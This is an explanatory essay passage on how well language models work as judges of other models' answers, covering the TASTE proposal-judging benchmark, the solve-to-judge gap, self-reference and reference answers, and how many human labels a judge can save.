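Judging is even harder when there is no reference solution and experts disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

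The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate the figure for human researchers at 77%, based on scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the original scorer. Nearly all the other models were within the range expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models at practical tasks. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the benchmark provides little evidence about which model judges best.

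Some of the failures came from applying the wrong criterion. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, but the models still gave this a lot of weight, especially when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same setup as its overall 60%, it got only about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs right, whereas random guessing would get about half. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

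Models have also become good at this general kind of research. Anthropic had AI agents develop methods for reducing ten kinds of misbehaviour in language models, and the best of these outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models design experiments and draw conclusions from them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the same results as the best human experts with less than half the computing power.

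The tasks in this contrast differ in more than the step from producing to judging, so it may not show the paradox. The agents and the experiment designers worked towards measurable results, and could try something and see whether it worked. In TASTE, the models had to predict people's opinions of work that nobody had carried out. Those opinions are also a less certain standard than a measured result, since researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before the discussions and the selection of confident judgements. A commenter on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong added that the people and the models both had too little to work with, since the people spent roughly ten minutes on each proposal and the models could not search the web.

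A newer model is not always a better judge of proposals either. Claude Opus 5 came out after Fable 5 but still scored near chance. This counts against the idea that judging improves automatically as models become more capable, but only weakly, because there are so few pairs. TASTE also does not measure how well these models would write proposals in answer to the same questions, so it cannot show that any of them judges worse than it solves. Testing this directly requires having one model solve and judge the same items, which is how researchers measure the solve-to-judge gap.

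## Why a good solver misjudges single answers, and what helps

Sun and colleagues measured the solve-to-judge gap in twelve models, eight of them specialised judges. Each model answered questions from three benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, which covers general knowledge, MATH, and the science test GPQA. It then picked the better of two answers to the same questions. The gap is the share of solved questions on which the model picked the wrong answer:

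P(judges wrongly | solves correctly)

In the paper's main chart, the gap ranges from 14.9% to 35.2%, depending on the model. The detailed results show a slightly wider range, 13.9% to 37.3%.

The same data also support the view that better solvers are better judges. Across the twelve models, the published averages for solving and judging correlate at 0.90. As with the rankings of Liu and colleagues, this is compatible with the gap because the correlation compares models' averages, whereas the gap is based on single verdicts.

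A judge that picks between two answers at random is wrong 50% of the time, so the gap should be compared with 50%. If a judge either identifies the right answer or guesses, a gap of 37.3% means that it identified the right answer without guessing on only about a quarter of the questions it had solved, and a gap of 13.9% means that it did so on nearly three quarters. These gaps are not comparable with the 21–23% in the trivia experiment of Oh and colleagues, where judges graded one answer at a time.

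Some of the solved questions were probably lucky guesses. GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing gets about 25% right, and the small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 32.0%. It misjudged 44.5% of the GPQA questions it had solved, which is unsurprising if it had guessed most of them. A guess is much less likely to be right on MATH, yet the same model still misjudged 33.7% of the questions it had solved there. The larger Qwen2.5-32B misjudged 25.3% on MATH, while a version of it with extra training in step-by-step reasoning misjudged only 6.9%. That version still misjudged 24.5% on GPQA.

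### Solving worse while judging

Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to a drop in solving ability when a model switches from answering to judging. They do not report the size of this drop, but they give an example. The point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the question asks for the sum of the coordinates of a point that must lie on y = f(x). Substituting gives 7 = 3f(8) + 1, so f(8) = 2, the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B solved this problem when answering it directly. As a judge, it preferred an answer that gave the point as (2, 2), praised its steps, and criticised the correct answer for using (8, 2).

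Sun and colleagues trained the model to solve each question before comparing the answers, so that it would use its own solution. They gave it half a point for a correct solution and half for a correct verdict. For tasks such as creative writing, where solutions aren't simply right or wrong, a separate model scored the solution. Average judging accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 67.0% to 72.7%, and the solve-to-judge gap fell from 37.3% to 21.1%.

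Rewarding only the solution made judging worse and widened the gap to 44.5%. Rewarding only the verdict narrowed it to 30.4%. So better solving during judging is not enough, and the model also has to learn to base its verdict on the solution. Part of the improvement may come from the instructions, though, because the prompt for the untrained model included an instruction to compare the two answers but none to solve the question first.

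### How closely solving and judging go together

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, studied the same relation in 11 judges on 21 tasks. The judges graded single answers from three weaker models. For each question, the researchers recorded whether the judge solved it (G), whether the judge graded the other model's answer correctly (J), and whether that answer was right (A).

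G and J can go together simply because some questions are easy. On an easy question, the judge probably finds the answer, the other model probably does too, and a lenient judge grades correctly just by accepting. A partial correlation removes this effect. It predicts G from A and J from A, then correlates what those predictions leave unexplained. In terms of the ordinary correlations r between each pair,

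r(G, J | A) = (r_GJ − r_GA × r_JA) / √[(1 − r_GA²)(1 − r_JA²)]

The paper's main results include 33 partial correlations, one for each of the 11 judges on each of three datasets. Of these, 25 were below 0.3 and none was above 0.5.

The link between solving and judging had looked much stronger when Lin and colleagues scored judging by F1. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 of 0.89 on questions it had solved and 0.33 on the rest. But F1 depends heavily on the share of answers that are right. A judge that accepts every answer has an F1 of 2b/(1 + b), where b is that share. Such a judge would also score 0.89 and 0.33 if, hypothetically, 80% of the answers were right on the questions Llama had solved and 20% on the rest. The actual judges did lean towards acceptance. On MMLU-Pro, the share of answers they accepted was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were right.

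Lin and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that judging ability is largely independent of solving ability. On MMLU-Pro, Llama's partial correlation between the two was 0.28, controlling for whether the judged answer was correct. If Llama solved questions as often as it judged answers correctly, that would correspond to judging accuracy about 28 percentage points higher on questions it had solved than on those it had not. That is a real advantage, but it leaves room for many wrong verdicts.

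### Giving the judge its own answer

The judges in that experiment already had instructions to solve each question before grading, but this alone did not make their verdicts closely reflect their knowledge. Lin and colleagues then tried self-reference, which adds to the prompt the answer the judge gave when it solved the question separately. The judge wrote that answer before seeing the one it had to grade, so the other model's mistakes could not influence what it wrote. The partial correlation rose by 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 values exceeded 0.5.

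The correlation can rise without the judge becoming more accurate. A judge that accepted only answers matching its own would judge correctly whenever it had solved the question, but would reject every correct answer when it had not. Its judging would therefore correlate strongly with its solving, even if it solved few questions.

On MMLU-Pro, self-reference raised the judges' scores on wrong answers to questions they had solved from 0.46–0.75 to 0.78–0.97. Lin and colleagues call these F1 scores, but F1 as they define it cannot be above zero when every answer is wrong, so these figures are presumably the shares of wrong answers that the judges rejected. On questions the judges had failed, their performance fell. Overall, self-reference improved F1 on MMLU-Pro only for judges that solved more than half the questions, a threshold that Lin and colleagues expect to differ between datasets.

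Krumdick and colleagues tested the same remedy against the grades of human experts. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with reference answers, and experts graded 1,200 model responses to these and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions. The table shows the chance-corrected agreement between GPT-4o and the experts when GPT-4o had to pick the correct one of two responses.

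| Reference given to GPT-4o | Questions it had solved | Questions it had failed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Human-written answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The other four judges followed a similar pattern. When comparing two responses, all five agreed more with the experts if they had their own answer to refer to, but only on questions they had solved.

Solving matters more here than the partial correlations suggest, probably in part because each pair contained one right and one wrong response, so a judge could not succeed by accepting every response. When GPT-4o graded single responses without a reference, the difference between solved and failed questions was smaller (0.46 against 0.16).

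Self-reference is especially risky when the model being judged is better than the judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that it can reverse a ranking. For example, a judge might get 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, while model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 plus 15 more. If the judge uses its own answers as the key, each model loses a point for every question that it gets right and the judge gets wrong. A therefore scores 95, and B, the better model, scores 85.

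The proof requires yes-or-no answers and models that get right everything the judge gets right. Real models don't always meet the second condition, but the effect on rankings can still be large. Dorner and colleagues used the answers of Llama-3 70B, which was 79% accurate on the knowledge test MMLU, to rank ten leading models, and the order changed considerably.

### Consistent models can repeat their mistakes

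Oh and colleagues treated agreement between a judge's grades and its own answers as a virtue and called it faithfulness. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, found that a related kind of consistency can come with more mistakes. In tests covering 491 concepts, they had ten models produce something with a given property and then check whether it had that property. In one test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, then had to answer the new question.

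More consistent models were more likely to reproduce medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed, even after adjusting for accuracy on a medical benchmark. An increase of 0.1 on the consistency scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, went with about 12% higher odds of reproducing a mistake.

The evidence is fairly thin. The analysis has 440 combinations of model and medical concept, but the relation holds only between models, so in effect it rests on ten models. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept. The relation also became much weaker when one test was excluded, in which a model gives a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then checks it. A model that approves whatever it sees can score well on many of these tests, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge they have not fully separated this tendency from consistent use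 of a concept.

The models in that study also checked only their own output, so the finding applies most directly to systems that review their own work, such as a coding agent that checks its own changes. For judges in general, it is a reason not to treat a judge's agreement with its own answer as evidence that the answer is right.

### Reference answers from a trusted source

A correct reference answer helps most on questions the judge cannot solve. In the experiment by Krumdick and colleagues, a human-written reference raised GPT-4o's agreement with the experts on those questions from 0.30 to 0.83. But someone has to check the reference. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers that MT-Bench supplies for its 40 mathematics and reasoning questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found a wrong answer or invalid reasoning in 15 of them.

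The researchers tested the effect of bad references by editing correct ones to contain a mistake. On questions GPT-4o could solve, average agreement across the five judges was 0.69 with human-written references, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with the edited ones. References that GPT-4o had written and humans had checked gave 0.61. People can therefore save effort by checking a model's answers instead of writing their own, though agreement is modestly lower. Writing and verifying a finance question with its answer took about an hour.

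Judges do not always follow the reference answer they receive. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and asked 13 judges to grade strictly by the reference supplied. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacements were random answers of the same type. Half the answers being graded matched the new reference, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 50%. The judges' most common error was to reject an answer that matched the reference.

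Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, had smaller drops. GPT-5 fell from 97.6% to 95.3% on the same test. Qwen-3-30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, but its reasoning version fell only to 85.2%. For GPT-4o, more explicit instructions reduced the drop on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 percentage points, while asking it to reason step by step increased it to 66.2.

A judge is sometimes right to override the reference. Krumdick and colleagues saw judges identify an error in an edited reference and still grade the response correctly. But a judge may also override a correct reference if it contradicts false or outdated information from the judge's training. People who use reference answers can check for this by reading a sample of cases in which the judge rejected an answer that matched the reference.

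### Choosing and checking a judge

Solving scores are useful for shortlisting models as judges, but the final choice should depend on how well each model judges. In the study by Sun and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 69.6% of the questions and judged 64.2% of the pairs correctly. RISE-Judge-Qwen2.5-32B, a specialised judge, solved fewer questions (64.1%) but judged more pairs correctly (70.0%).

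The direct way to measure how well a model judges is to have people label a sample of answers from the task and compare the model's verdicts with theirs. The sample should include answers from the models that the judge will evaluate, because Zhou and colleagues found that judges catch far fewer of a strong model's errors than of a weak model's. It also helps to have the judge solve the questions. If it agrees with people much less often on the questions it gets wrong, it needs reference answers for that kind of question.

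The results should give the true positive rate and the true negative rate separately, because an overall agreement rate doesn't show which kind of error the judge makes. Dorner and colleagues show that with an agreement rate of r, the judge's score for a model can be off by up to 1 − r in either direction. If we know only that a judge agrees with the truth 85% of the time, we can be sure of the order of two models only when they differ by more than 30 percentage points, and leading models often differ by just one or two.

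Measuring a judge's true negative rate takes many labels when most answers are right. If a model is right 90% of the time, 100 labelled answers contain only about 10 wrong ones. A judge that rejects 8 of those 10 has an estimated true negative rate of 80%, plus or minus roughly 25 points. Labelling more wrong answers, including some from weaker models, makes the estimate more precise, but a rate measured on weaker models' answers may be too high.

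Once both rates are known, evaluators can use them to correct the scores. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes them in its estimate of a model's performance and can let them vary by kind of output. According to the paper, most evaluations either treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or adjust for errors with rules of thumb.

### How many human labels a judge can save

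Correcting a judge's scores still takes human labels, and Dorner and colleagues worked out how many a judge can save. In the standard method, the judge grades a large number N of answers, and both the judge and people grade a smaller number n. The average difference between the human and judge scores on the smaller set estimates the judge's bias, which is then added to its average on the large set as a correction:

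estimate = (judge's average on N answers) + (average of human score − judge score on n answers)

This correction removes the bias, but it is uncertain because the number of human labels, n, is small. How much the judge helps depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and the true ones. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, the best unbiased method is at most as precise as collecting 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many human labels and using no judge.

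Their main theorem concerns judges that agree with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right. For these judges, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5, so the judge can at most double the effective number of human labels. An evaluation that would need 1,000 human labels without a judge still needs at least 500 with one. The theorem assumes right-or-wrong scores and methods that do not model how the judge's errors depend on the question.

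Many judges save far less than half of the labels. If a judge with GPT-4's rates on the trivia questions GPT-4 had solved (79% and 80%) graded a model that was right 88% of the time, ρ² would be about 0.18, so the judge could save at most 18%.

In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that using a model as judge cut the labels needed by more than half only when leading models judged much weaker ones. The limit does not apply when judging is substantially easier than solving, as when the judge only has to compare an answer with a trusted reference. But someone still has to write or check that reference, which offsets part of the saving in labels.
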